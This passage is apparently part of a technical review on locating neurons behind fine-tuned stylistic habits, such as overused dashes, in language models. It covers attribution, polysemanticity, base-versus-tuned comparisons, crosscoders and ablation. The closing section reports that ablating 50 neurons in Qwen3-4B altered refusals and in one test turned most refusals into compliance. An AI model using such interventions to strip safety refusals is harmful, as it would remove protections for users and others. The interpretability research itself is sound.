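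Relevance propagation also addresses the problem. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version called RelP. RelP runs the model normally, but it calculates gradients as if the divisor in each normalising step, the attention weights, and the sigmoid inside Swish were constants. It then multiplies the neuron's activation by this modified gradient.

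RelP also corrects double counting. With the sigmoid fixed, a gated neuron multiplies two quantities that both depend on the same input, and an ordinary gradient counts the input's full contribution for each. An effect that passed through three later MLP layers would count eight times. RelP halves the gradient at each of these products so that the contributions add up to the right total, and it needs only one backward pass. However, it ignores changes in where the model attends. If a neuron encourages dashes by making a later attention head attend to an earlier dash, RelP does not count that effect.

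Arora and colleagues tested the rankings on subject-verb agreement in the Llama 3.1 8B base model. They gave it openings such as "The secretaries near the cars" and measured how strongly it preferred "have" to "has". For each of four sentence types, they ranked neurons on 300 pairs of singular and plural examples, kept the highest-ranked ones, and replaced the activations of all the others with averages. On 40 further pairs per type, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost completely, while ranking by integrated gradients took more neurons to reach the same level. These counts treat the same neuron at two token positions as two neurons.

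Agreement resembles a stylistic choice, such as that between a dash and a comma, because in both cases the model chooses between competing tokens. RelP's benefit may depend on the size of the parts it ranks. On a benchmark for ranking connections between whole attention heads and MLP layers, its average error was 0.08, the same as for a plain one-step gradient method.

### Neurons that are active on everything

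Some neurons get high scores whatever the task. Arora and colleagues found twelve that appeared in every dataset and at many token positions, and removed them from the results by hand. Someone studying dashes could also rank neurons for an unrelated choice, such as "is" versus "are", and exclude those near the top of both lists.

Arora and colleagues also used AUROC, which makes the comparison without a hand-made list. It is the probability that a neuron's contribution is larger on a random example with some property than on a random example without it. A neuron that contributes equally everywhere gets about 0.5, and one that separates the two kinds of example perfectly gets 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the size of the contribution, so a neuron that always adds 0.002 before a dash and 0.001 before a comma also gets 1. A useful candidate needs both a high AUROC and a contribution large enough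 to matter.

Filtering could also discard a neuron that carries the habit. If fine-tuning strengthened a neuron that affects all punctuation, that neuron might cause much of the dash habit, yet it would appear on almost every list and be filtered out. The discarded neurons are therefore worth testing as a separate group.

### Whether neurons are sensible units

All these methods assume that a neuron is a reasonable thing to rank. The older objection is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call *polysemanticity*. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The superposition hypothesis explains this by proposing that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a combination of neurons and uses each neuron in many combinations. If that is right, a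 neuron at the top of a dash ranking may also respond to unrelated things, and the habit may correspond to a direction across many neurons.

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) write in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* that such evidence led the field to study directions instead. The usual tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Shafran and colleagues note that these features often perform poorly when researchers intervene on them to test for causal effects.

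Several results from 2026 favour neurons again. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features on the agreement task and found that, with RelP, a similarly small number of either could account for the model's choice. They argue that earlier comparisons underrated neurons because they used the entries of an MLP layer's output vector, each of which mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons. Using the neurons' own activations made the necessary set about 100 times smaller.

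Arora and colleagues also found a single neuron with a large effect in the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and varied the neuron's activation between zero and twice its normal value. In most cases, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state. This shows that one neuron can strongly affect factual recall in a tuned model, but not that any neuron has such an effect on style. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete set of neurons is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

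Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire make a more general case. Nick Cammarata, who had helped to popularise polysemanticity, argued in an October 2026 essay that the neuron that responds to both cats and cars is detecting a V-shaped outline they share. He treats each neuron as having two "poles", one for positive activation and one for negative. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90 per cent of these poles have one main function.

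He also revisited GPT-2 XL. In 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of its neurons, but he now thinks that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, the Hindustan Times reported in *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The blogger thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that the figures behind the apparent jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent are not comparable.

The critics mostly object to what counts as one meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of his examples still look polysemantic. Cammarata proposes, for example, that a neuron's response to "do it yourself" is an extension of its response to the letters "iy". By that standard, a determined observer could probably find a common theme in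 many mixed lists.

A follow-up by Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues partly addresses this by testing whether descriptions of neurons make correct predictions. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and a second model could use a description to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The researchers also removed neurons and replaced their strong activations with values predicted from the descriptions, which repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. The first test is much easier to pass, because random text is easy to rule out. For example, a description may separate dash-heavy essays from random web pages without showing whether the neuron responds to dashes or commas.

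Tigges and colleagues also found that most of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest activations. When they removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations at each step, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They concede that some neurons are polysemantic. Applying the 2.9 per cent figure to style is risky because a modest shift from commas to dashes barely changes the average error over all text, so it could depend on weak activations that look dispensable. DPO's effect on toxicity, for example, came mostly from many small shifts. Researchers could test this directly by removing the weak activations from a model with a dash habit and counting the dashes.

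Even if Cammarata is right, a single neuron might not explain a habit. He claims that most neurons have one main job, but hundreds of neurons could contribute to the same job. The agreement task needed about 200, although it involves a simple choice between two forms of a verb. Neurons with one clear job would make a list of candidates easier to interpret, but not necessarily short.

### Why the top of the list looks too good

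The best of 100,000 scores will look impressive even if none of the neurons has anything to do with the habit. If an experimenter compares 20 texts with dashes and 20 without, and the neurons' activations vary randomly and independently, the highest Cohen's d will be about 1.6, twice the value that researchers conventionally call large. Neurons in a real model are not independent, so the figure will differ. The experimenter can estimate the figure for a real model by repeatedly shuffling the labels on the texts, ranking the neurons again and recording the highest score.

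More texts reduce the problem. Enkhbayar reports 156 passages by Melville and 153 by GPT-4, for which the highest chance value would be about 0.5. These counts are hard to reconcile with his method, because dividing 14,000 words as he describes would give only about 50 passages for each author. Even with 50 passages each, chance would rarely produce a value much above 0.9. His largest value is 1.4 in the text and 3.12 in the tables, so the ranking probably reflects real differences between the two sets of prose. Selection is a bigger concern in his ablations, where the 50-neuron result in the abstract is the largest improvement among ten group tests.

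Selecting the highest-scoring neurons also exaggerates real effects. If ten neurons each have a true score of 1.0 and random error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest of the ten measured scores will average about 1.8. On new prompts, the selected neuron will average 1.0, so the original score overstates its effect by nearly 80 per cent on average.

The remedy is to rank neurons on one set of prompts, fix the list, and measure the candidates on a separate set. The experimenter should also set the number of neurons, the layers and the strength of any intervention beforehand, because choosing the best of several settings has the same effect as choosing the best neuron. In one example about Dallas, Arora and colleagues selected 23 of 257 high-scoring neurons by hand because their descriptions were meaningful, and tuned how strongly to push each group on that same question. Pushing five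 of the six groups changed the model's top answer, but this is weaker evidence than their test of the capital neuron on all 50 questions.

The prompts used to test the neurons need to differ enough from those used to rank them. The 40 held-out pairs in the agreement test came from the same templates as the 300 used for ranking, so they guard against chance but don't show that the neurons matter in ordinary prose. For a dash habit, the experimenter might rank neurons using essays on some topics, then test them on essays on other topics, emails, and answers to questions. The experimenter has to change each neuron's activation and measure how often the model writes a dash, because a neuron that only detects dashes could pass a test that just measured its activation again.

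## Comparing the base and tuned models neuron by neuron

If neuron 500 of layer 14 ranks first for dashes in a tuned model, the next step is to look at the same neuron in the base model. Its behavior there helps show whether fine-tuning gave the neuron its role or only made more use of it.

### Why the numbering carries over

Each neuron in the base model can be compared with the neuron of the same number in the tuned model, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and adjusts them in small steps, so each neuron keeps its place. The same comparison would be meaningless for two networks trained separately. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary because the layer adds up their outputs. Swapping neurons 500 and 501, together with all their weights, would leave the layer's output unchanged. Similar neurons in two separately trained networks would therefore have the same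 number only by chance.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) matches attention heads by number in the same way, on the grounds that the two models share an architecture and a tokenizer. Separately trained models can share those too, so the matching is justified instead by the two models having started from the same weights.

A neuron with the same number can have a different function after tuning, even if its own weights stay the same, because the layers around it may have changed.

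Experiments on repeated words show how the input can change. In *Automatic or Controlled*, Ren and Wang (2026) showed seven base models and eight tuned ones the same nouns several times, and asked each time whether the noun named something living. In the base models, earlier appearances of a noun raised confidence in the right answer by about the same amount whether one or fifteen other items came in between. In six of the eight tuned models, the increase was smaller when more items came in between. Disabling attention heads that retrieve earlier occurrences of a word sharply reduced the increase only in the base models.

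This task is unrelated to style, but a dash neuron that responds to earlier dashes in an essay could lose part of its input in the same way.

### Activations on identical text

The most direct way to compare the models is to run both on the same text and record each neuron's activation at every position. If a neuron averages 0.8 just before a dash in the tuned model and 0.3 in the base model, tuning has made it more active there.

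*Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) compared whole patterns of neuron activation before and after models were fine-tuned on a subject area. It used edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. It found small distances in models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 families and concluded that the original neurons remain "largely reusable". But a summary of a whole layer could easily miss a dash neuron, because even five neurons that changed completely would make up only 0.03 per cent of a layer of 14,336.

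Using identical text is hard because of the chat template, the marker tokens that separate a user's message from the model's answer. A tuned model has been trained with these markers, while a base model may have had almost no training on them. If each model gets its usual prompt, the last token might be a marker in one and a question mark in the other. If both get plain text, the unfamiliar format may weaken the tuned model's habit.

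A useful control is therefore to run the tuned model both with and without the chat template. If a neuron's activation differs as much between those runs as between the models, the template could explain the whole difference. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement* used a partial version of this control. Its base model needed plain prompts with different wording, so the study also ran the tuned model with that wording inside the chat template. The prompts then matched in wording but still differed in format.

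Comparing a neuron's average activation can also mislead when each model is run on text it generated itself. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 2 before every dash and 0 elsewhere, in both models. If the tuned model writes ten dashes per 1,000 tokens and the base model writes three, the neuron's average activation is 0.02 in the tuned model and 0.006 in the base model. The average is more than three times as high in the tuned model, although the neuron behaves identically in both. The comparison should instead run both models on the same texts, as Lin and colleagues did when comparing predictions, and these should include writing by people and by each model.

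Even a perfectly matched comparison includes everything that changed between the two models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined chat models that had received extra training on a narrow subject. The activation differences were much larger when these models were compared with the base model than with the ordinary chat model, because they then included the effects of all the chat training. Traces of the narrow subject were still detectable, but it was the last thing those models had learned, so a dash habit acquired during general tuning might be harder to separate. Where developers release intermediate checkpoints, comparing the models just before and after DPO would exclude the changes from supervised fine-tuning.

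### Changes in a neuron's own weights

Comparing weights avoids the problems with prompts because it requires no text. The experimenter calculates the cosine similarity between each of a neuron's gate, up and output vectors in the base model and the corresponding vector in the tuned model. The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction.

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares base and tuned models on the neurons whose activity predicts that a tuned model will give a false answer. These neurons are very rare, and the reported share for Llama-3.1-8B works out to about nine. The researchers ranked all the neurons in each model by how much their up and output vectors had changed during tuning, from 0 for the most changed to 1 for the least, so a random selection would average 0.5. The selected neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral-Small, and their averages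 in the Gemma and Llama models were above 0.58. Gao and colleagues infer that tuning mostly preserved neurons that already existed.

The result is strong for Mistral-Small, but an average near 0.58 would be only slightly better than chance. The measure also leaves out the gate vector, which largely determines when a neuron is active. And cosine similarity ignores length, so tuning could double a neuron's output vector, and thus its effect, without lowering the similarity.

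Small changes in direction can matter too. Suppose a gate vector has 2,048 weights with a typical size of 0.02, and the entries of the residual stream x are all 1 or −1. If tuning shifts each weight by 0.001, with the same sign as the corresponding entry of x, the cosine similarity between the old and new gate vectors is still about 0.999, but gate · x rises by 2,048 × 0.001, or about 2. That could take it from −1 to 1. If up · x is 2, the activation then goes from about −0.5 to 1.5, which reverses the neuron's effect on the output.

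Real weight changes rarely line up with the input so perfectly, but some alignment is normal because gradient descent moves a gate vector along the inputs it receives in training. A high similarity between a neuron's base and tuned weights therefore shows that the weights barely moved, but the neuron's behaviour may still have changed, as with DPO's effect on toxicity.

### Overlap between ranked lists

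Researchers can also rank the neurons separately in each model and count how many appear on both lists. Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, did this for two harmless tasks, about capital cities and subject-verb agreement. They ranked neurons by the difference in average activation between two sets of prompts and took the top 200 in each model. The last column of this table is calculated from the models' sizes and the layers containing the top neurons.

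| Model | Task | Shared neurons out of 200 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Capitals | 29 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Subject-verb agreement | 39 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Capitals | 58 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Subject-verb agreement | 24 | 0.5 |

Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers with 8,192 MLP neurons each, or 131,072 in total. Two random lists of 200 would share about 0.3 neurons on average (200 × 200 / 131,072). This baseline is too low because most of the top neurons were in the last three layers. For capitals, these layers contained 178 of the 200 in the base model and 173 in the tuned model. Random choices within the three layers would share about 1.3 neurons (178 × 173 / 24,576). Even if both lists came entirely from one layer, they would share only about five neurons by chance. The Qwen figures are based on 36 layers of 11,008 neurons each.

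Herring and colleagues give the right number of layers for these two models. They wrongly list 16 layers for the Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which have 32 and 80 layers respectively, but this doesn't affect the overlap figures.

The overlap is far above chance but still small, since 71 to 88 per cent of the neurons on the tuned model's list are missing from the base model's. Herring and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning largely replaces individual neurons. That may be right, but their figures don't establish it. Their lists have the same sharp cut-off as those of Lai and colleagues, so a small change in rank can move a neuron on or off a list.

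The rankings are also probably noisy, since each used only eight prompts of each kind. Suppose 200 neurons respond most strongly to the task, but each ranking includes only a random half of them and fills the remaining places with neurons that respond slightly less. Two rankings of the same unchanged model would then share only about 200 × ½ × ½ = 50 neurons. In that case an overlap of 39 would suggest little change, but it would suggest a great deal if two rankings of the same model shared 180. Herring and colleagues don't report how many neurons two rankings of the same model share, so we can't tell which case applies.

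The choice of tasks is another reason for doubt. The base model already handles subject-verb agreement, and there is little reason to expect chat training to rebuild that ability with different neurons. Yet only 12 to 20 per cent of the agreement neurons appear on both lists. Noise or a change in the prompt's format seems at least as likely to explain the low overlap as a real change in which neurons the model uses. The researchers recorded activations at the last token of each prompt, the position a chat template would affect most.

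A different ranking of neurons produced much higher overlap between base and tuned models. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for "keystone neurons", which are highly active on every kind of task and which a model cannot work without. They also count single rows or columns of the attention matrices as neurons. Overlap was high in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 mixture-of-experts and Llama 3 families, but much lower in Gemma 3.

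Ji and colleagues also made the same-model comparison that Herring and colleagues did not. They repeated the search with five separate groups of prompts, and in most models the average overlap between the resulting sets (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either) was 80 to 95 per cent. The lowest was about 74 per cent, so their rankings are much less noisy than a ranking from sixteen prompts is likely to be. This stability is partly due to how they selected neurons, though, because a neuron that is active on everything will stand out whatever the prompt. Neurons involved in a dash habit would probably be harder to find consistently.

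An overlap percentage needs a stated denominator. Ji and colleagues counted 30 keystone neurons in Llama-3.1-8B before tuning and 90 after. If all 30 are among the 90, the overlap is 100 per cent of the base model's list but only 33 per cent of the tuned model's. In Gemma 3, the set shrank from 218 to 96, although Ji and colleagues describe tuning as mainly "thickening" an existing set.

### New machinery or old machinery in a new role

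Fine-tuning might turn a neuron that had little to do with dashes into a dash neuron, or it might make more use of a neuron that already raised the dash score. These possibilities lead to different predictions.

| Evidence | New machinery | Reused machinery |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron's own weights | Large change | Little change |
| Where it is active in the same text | Different places in the two models | Similar places, perhaps more strongly after tuning |
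| Its effect on dashes in the base model | Little or none | Already raises the dash score |
| Overlap of ranked lists | Far below that of two rankings of one model | Close to that of two rankings of one model |

In an intermediate case, tuning could leave a neuron's gate vector alone but turn its output vector towards the dash token. The neuron would be active in the same places as before but have a new effect. Herring and colleagues, who mainly study refusal, describe a comparable case there, in which similar neurons exist in the base model but affect behaviour only after tuning.

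In *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) reported early evidence supporting the view that fine-tuning reuses what the base model already has. They compared LLaMA with its tuned version, Vicuna, and a Mistral base model with its tuned version. They extracted the 300 main directions from the weights of each MLP layer, listed the words closest to each direction, and had ChatGPT describe what the words had in common. One direction in Vicuna's last layer matched hyphenated terms such as "state-of-the-art", so a direction can represent something close to punctuation.

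The shift after tuning was small. The share of directions useful for writing rose from 51.5 to 53.5 per cent, and the share for coding from 28.6 to 29.5 per cent, while the share for translation fell by about one point. The balance between word structure, syntax and meaning didn't change significantly. Wu and colleagues conclude that tuning rotates existing knowledge towards users' tasks. They also found that attention heads in LLaMA's first eight layers encoded more relationships involving instruction verbs such as "write" and "create" after tuning, which could alter the input to neurons in later layers.

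These results are too coarse to show whether a dash neuron is new. A language model assigned the labels, each direction combines many neurons, and a direction that promotes dashes would probably be labeled "writing" before and after tuning. The study also left out reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Some behavioural evidence supports the same conclusion. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* reports that models learned to follow instructions in general after training only on responses without instructions, or only on poetry. Neither kind of training shows how to follow most kinds of instruction, so the models probably had much of this ability beforehand.

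Gao and colleagues tested reuse more directly. They trained a classifier on the activity of their selected neurons in the tuned models, then applied it unchanged to the base models. It distinguished false answers from correct ones better than guessing in all six models. But this is weak evidence, because classifiers built on randomly chosen neurons also beat guessing in the tuned models, with 56 to 68 per cent accuracy on one set of trivia questions, against 70 to 84 per cent for the selected neurons. Gao and colleagues compared their classifier only with guessing in the base models, so it may have relied on information that is spread across the whole network.

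*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement* suggests that tuning can also strengthen parts that already contribute. The ten early attention heads with the largest effects in tuned Llama-3.1-8B had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 in the base model. Picking the strongest heads in the tuned model exaggerates the difference. A line fitted to all the early heads has a slope of 1.33, which suggests an increase of about a third.

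Overall, the evidence favours reuse, though it comes from studies of false answers, sycophancy and general instruction-following. Reuse is also a plausible explanation for a tuned model's use of dashes, because a base model must already predict them in human prose. None of these studies compared the neurons behind a stylistic habit before and after tuning.

### Comparing learned features instead of neurons

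If a habit corresponds to a direction across many neurons, matching individual neurons could miss it. A *crosscoder* extends the sparse autoencoder to two models at once. It reads the activations of both models on the same text and describes them with one shared list of features, each of which has a separate direction in each model:

base activations ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

tuned activations ≈ f₁t₁ + f₂t₂ + …

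Here f₁ is how strongly feature 1 is active on the current token, b₁ is its direction in the base model, and t₁ is its direction in the tuned model. Each sum also includes a constant vector. If b₁ has zero length, the feature contributes nothing to the description of the base model, so it seems to exist only in the tuned one. Early crosscoder studies found many such features and suggested that fine-tuning had introduced them.

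Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the training method could create this appearance. The original crosscoder has a penalty on the lengths of the feature directions, which can shrink a weak direction to nothing. Suppose that a concept contributes 2.0 to the tuned model's activations and 0.3 to the base model's, and that f is fixed at 1. With a penalty of 0.6 per unit of length, the crosscoder chooses the base length that minimises

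(0.3 − length)² + 0.6 × length

For the base model, the minimum is at a length of zero. The same calculation for the tuned model gives a length of 1.7, so the feature looks exclusive to the tuned model, although the base model contains the concept too.

The crosscoder can also split one shared concept into two features. A single feature with length 1 in both models incurs a penalty on 1 + 1 units, and so do two separate features of length 1, one for each model, so the penalty does not favor representing the concept as shared. Minder and colleagues found pairs of features that pointed in exactly the same direction, even though each feature appeared exclusive to one model.

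To detect both errors, they calculated how much each supposedly exclusive feature had to be scaled to best fit the base model's activations, then divided that by the scaling that best fit the tuned model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. In Gemma 2 2B, the original method labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the tuned model, but most failed this test.

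A different training method, BatchTopK, largely solved the problem. It limits how many features can be active at once and drops the penalty on length. Splitting a concept in two now uses two of the limited places, so training favors a single shared feature. Most of the features this version labelled as exclusive passed the test. They included features for refusals, for questions about the model's own experiences, and for false statements by the user. A few, such as those for rewriting requests and the requested length of a response, are closer to style.

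About 40 per cent of the exclusive features were active mainly on chat-template tokens. This may reflect how chat models work, since these tokens mark which role the model should play. But an experimenter looking for a dash feature needs to check that it is active where dashes occur, and not only at the start of every answer.

The method also works better for some habits than others. The two models' predictions differed more than three times as much over the first few tokens of an answer as over the whole answer. When the crosscoder's reconstruction of the tuned model's activations replaced the base model's activations, this gap shrank by 78 per cent over the first few tokens but only 59 per cent over full answers. Over full answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as its features did. A crosscoder might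 therefore find a stock opening more easily than a tendency to use dashes throughout an essay.

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that even the improved crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that is now active in different places. An exclusive feature also does not identify a neuron, because it is a direction in the residual stream that many neurons may help to produce. An experimenter who found a dash feature could compare its direction with the output vectors of neurons in earlier layers, then check whether the best-matching neurons already pointed in that direction in the base model.

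## Switching neurons off, turning them up or replacing their values

Experimenters can test the candidate neurons by changing their activations, but not the model's weights, while the model generates text, then counting the dashes again. At each token position, they overwrite the neuron's activation with another value and let the rest of the computation run normally.

### Five ways to change an activation

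Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 at a position where a dash might come next, and each unit of activation adds 0.6 to the dash's *logit*, its score before the model converts scores into probabilities. The neuron then adds 1.2 to the logit. If the dash has a probability of 10 per cent, its odds are 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111. If switching the neuron off lowers the dash's logit by 1.2 and leaves every other token's logit unchanged, it multiplies the odds by e^−1.2, or about 0.301. The odds fall to about 0.0335, a probability of about 3.2 per cent.

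Setting the activation to zero in this way is called zero ablation. The table compares it with four other interventions on the same neuron.

| Intervention | New activation | Dash probability | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 3.2% | What happens if the neuron adds nothing? |
| Mean ablation | 0.4, its average over many texts | 4.1% | Does it matter that the neuron responds to this text in particular? |
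| Resampling | Its value on a randomly chosen text | Varies with the text | Does it matter that the activation fits this text? |
| Patching | 0.5, its value on a prompt that favours a comma | 4.3% | How much of the difference between the two prompts passes through the neuron? |
| Amplification | 4, twice its normal value | 27% | Does more of this neuron produce more dashes? |

Zero and mean ablation can lead to opposite conclusions about a neuron that is active everywhere. Suppose its activation averages 1.9 and is 2 just before a dash. Zero ablation lowers the dash's logit by 1.2, but mean ablation lowers it by only 0.06 and hardly changes the dash's probability. Such a neuron raises the dash's logit at every position, which could plausibly cause overuse, but an experimenter relying on mean ablation would dismiss it.

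Mean ablation can also give a neuron a value it never normally has. If the activation is 0 on nine texts out of ten and 4 on the tenth, the average is 0.4. Resampling uses only values that occur, but the experimenter has to repeat it with many texts because each one gives a different result.

All five interventions can have side effects if the neuron is polysemantic. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that such a neuron typically activates at a different level for each concept, and suggests intervening only when the activation is in the range for the target concept. If the neuron above has activations near 2 before dashes and near 6 in computer code, the experimenter could limit the intervention to activations between 1 and 3.

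The effect on the dash rate also depends on how likely a dash already was. Subtracting 1.2 from the logit cuts a 10 per cent chance of a dash to about 3 per cent, which removes about two-thirds of the dashes at such positions, but it cuts a 90 per cent chance only to 73 per cent. The same neuron could therefore account for most of a model's dashes in one kind of writing and few of them in another.

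### Neurons that change every score at once

The calculation above assumes that the neuron affects only the dash's logit. Some neurons instead affect all the logits together, through the step that normalises the residual stream before the unembedding matrix. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies one such type, called entropy neurons. An entropy neuron adds a large vector in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero, so it contributes very little to any logit directly. But the vector makes the residual stream longer, and the normalising step then shrinks everything in the stream. This moves all the logits closer together and makes the model less confident.

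An entropy neuron can change the dash rate even though it has nothing to do with dashes specifically. Suppose a comma and a dash are the only plausible next tokens, and the comma's logit is higher by 2, which gives the dash a probability of about 12 per cent. If the neuron shrinks all the logits by a fifth, the gap falls to 1.6 and the dash's probability rises to about 17 per cent. At a position where the dash has the higher logit, the same change would make a dash less likely.

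Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism on six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small. They fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured how much the model's prediction error changed, then repeated the test with the normalising factor held at its original value. Holding the factor constant removed a substantial part of the entropy neurons' effect, and in some cases most of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They found similar neurons in several model families, in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

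They also found "token frequency" neurons in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, which raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is. Commas are much more common than em dashes, so a neuron that raises the logits of common tokens should make commas more likely relative to em dashes.

These results concern confidence, not style or fine-tuning, but they suggest a simple check. If switching off a neuron thought to control dashes changes the rates of colons, semicolons and rare words by similar amounts, the neuron probably affects the model's confidence in general.

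### A punctuation mark and a construction

A dash is a single token, so an experimenter can measure the model's choice of it at one position. "Not X but Y" is harder to test because it spans several tokens. Lowering the logit of "not" would prevent some sentences like "This is not a tool but a partner", but it would also remove ordinary negations. Lowering the logit of "but" comes too late, because the model has already written "This is not a tool" and can add "It is a partner" as a new sentence. A program that searches for "not X but Y" would then find fewer matches, although the model is still making the same contrast. The model may also start to favor a contrast before it writes "not", in which case the relevant activations are at earlier positions.

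One solution is to measure the probability of whole answers. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, did this for verse and prose. They collected a model's answers to 50 questions, once with an instruction to write in prose and once in verse. They then gave the model the prose prompt, patched in one attention head's output from the verse prompt, and calculated:

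score = log P(verse answer) − log P(prose answer)

A head with a high score makes the whole verse answer more likely relative to the prose answer. The researchers chose heads instead of neurons because heads move information between tokens. They then steered the model by changing the outputs of the highest-scoring heads.

The results for verse were mixed. In Qwen-14B, steering the selected heads by adding the average difference between verse and prose worked 28 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent for randomly chosen heads. Another steering method overwrites each head's output with its average on verse prompts. With that method, the selected heads succeeded 20 per cent of the time, while heads chosen by a simple classifier that only detects verse succeeded 45 per cent of the time. These figures are averages over many settings, including some that steer too weakly or too strongly, so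 the comparisons are more informative than the percentages. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report that their selection method beats the classifier overall, but the verse results in this model don't clearly support that.

This evidence concerns a style the user requested, not a habit acquired in fine-tuning. An experimenter could adapt the score to "not X but Y" by preparing pairs of answers that differ only in that construction and patching neurons instead of attention heads. The pairs would need to match closely in content, because otherwise differences in content would dominate the score.

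Single neurons can carry information about a whole passage. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes a first-layer neuron in GPT-2 Small that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Such a neuron could affect many later word choices, but its ability to distinguish the two varieties doesn't show that it makes the model write in either.

### From one neuron to small groups

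The best evidence that a few neurons can control word choice comes from grammar. Miller and Neo described an early case in *We found an neuron in GPT-2* (2023). They gave GPT-2 Large a prompt ending "I climbed up the apple tree and picked", for which its top prediction was "an", with a probability of 64 per cent. Changing "apple" to "lemon" made it predict "a". They then ran the lemon prompt again, patched in one neuron's activation from the apple prompt, and measured how far this moved the model back towards "an":

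share recovered = (patched − lemon) / (apple − lemon)

Each term is the logit of "an" minus the logit of "a". Patching a single neuron in layer 31 recovered 50 per cent of the difference, and patching the layer's whole MLP recovered 49 per cent, so the other neurons in the layer made no net contribution. In a sample of about 10 million tokens, the model was more likely to predict "an" when this neuron's activation was higher.

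The patching result comes from one prompt, and several other neurons also have output vectors that favour "an". The result is strong evidence that a single neuron can greatly affect a single word, but it concerns grammar in a base model. Miller and Neo also found a neuron that seemed to promote "though" but also promoted "however". If a tuned model began too many sentences with "However", switching off such a neuron might also remove useful instances of "though".

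The six neurons that Shilov and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B act one step later, once the model has written "an". Switching off all six on a prompt ending "services play an" changed the model's top prediction from "essential" to "crucial". On average, switching them off changed the probability of the model's original top word by 0.42.

They also tried the reverse, removing all 86,016 neurons in the six layers that contain these neurons except the six and four others that matter on a wide range of prompts. The top word's probability changed by only 0.08 on average. The six neurons are nearly enough to replace the MLP computation in those layers, though the attention blocks and the other 26 layers were still working normally.

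One of the formatting groups that Shilov and colleagues found completes commands in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and consists of eleven neurons in ten layers. In one example, the model was almost certain to write "bar" after a backslash, but without these neurons it gave another backslash a probability of 94 per cent. However, completing these commands is a matter of correct formatting, unlike a preference for dashes.

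One group of two neurons lowers the probability of "fractions", which rose from 21 to 74 per cent in one example when the researchers removed the pair. About a fifth of the groups they classified suppress particular tokens in this way, and these could be more relevant to overused words. If a base model has neurons that suppress dashes, fine-tuning could produce a dash habit by making them less active. Switching them off in the tuned model would then add even more dashes, and the experimenter would have to amplify them to reduce the habit. The researchers looked for these groups in the base model, so none of them shows a habit acquired in fine-tuning.

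### Habits from tuning

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, studied behaviour that models acquire in tuning. They measured the difference between the average logits of two sets of opening words, such as "No" and "Yes". They then ran the model on two versions of a prompt, such as one with a true premise and one with a false premise, and ranked neurons by the change in each neuron's activation multiplied by its direct effect on the logit difference. Unlike the gradient scores, this ranking leaves out a neuron's effects through later layers.

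Of these experiments, their test of refusals comes closest to examining a stylistic habit acquired in fine-tuning. Qwen3-4B often declines harmful requests with a stock phrase such as "I'm unable to assist with that request". Switching off 50 of its 350,208 MLP neurons changed the form of the reply to 80 per cent of 520 such requests. In 57 per cent of cases, the model replaced the stock refusal with a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. Only three replies complied, and all three included disclaimers. The neurons seem to affect the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse.

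The separation is imperfect because another 96 replies were too hedged to classify. In a smaller test in the same paper, Liu and colleagues removed the 50 neurons and counted 12 of 14 former refusals as compliance. They generated only 60 tokens per reply, so they may have counted some warnings as compliance.

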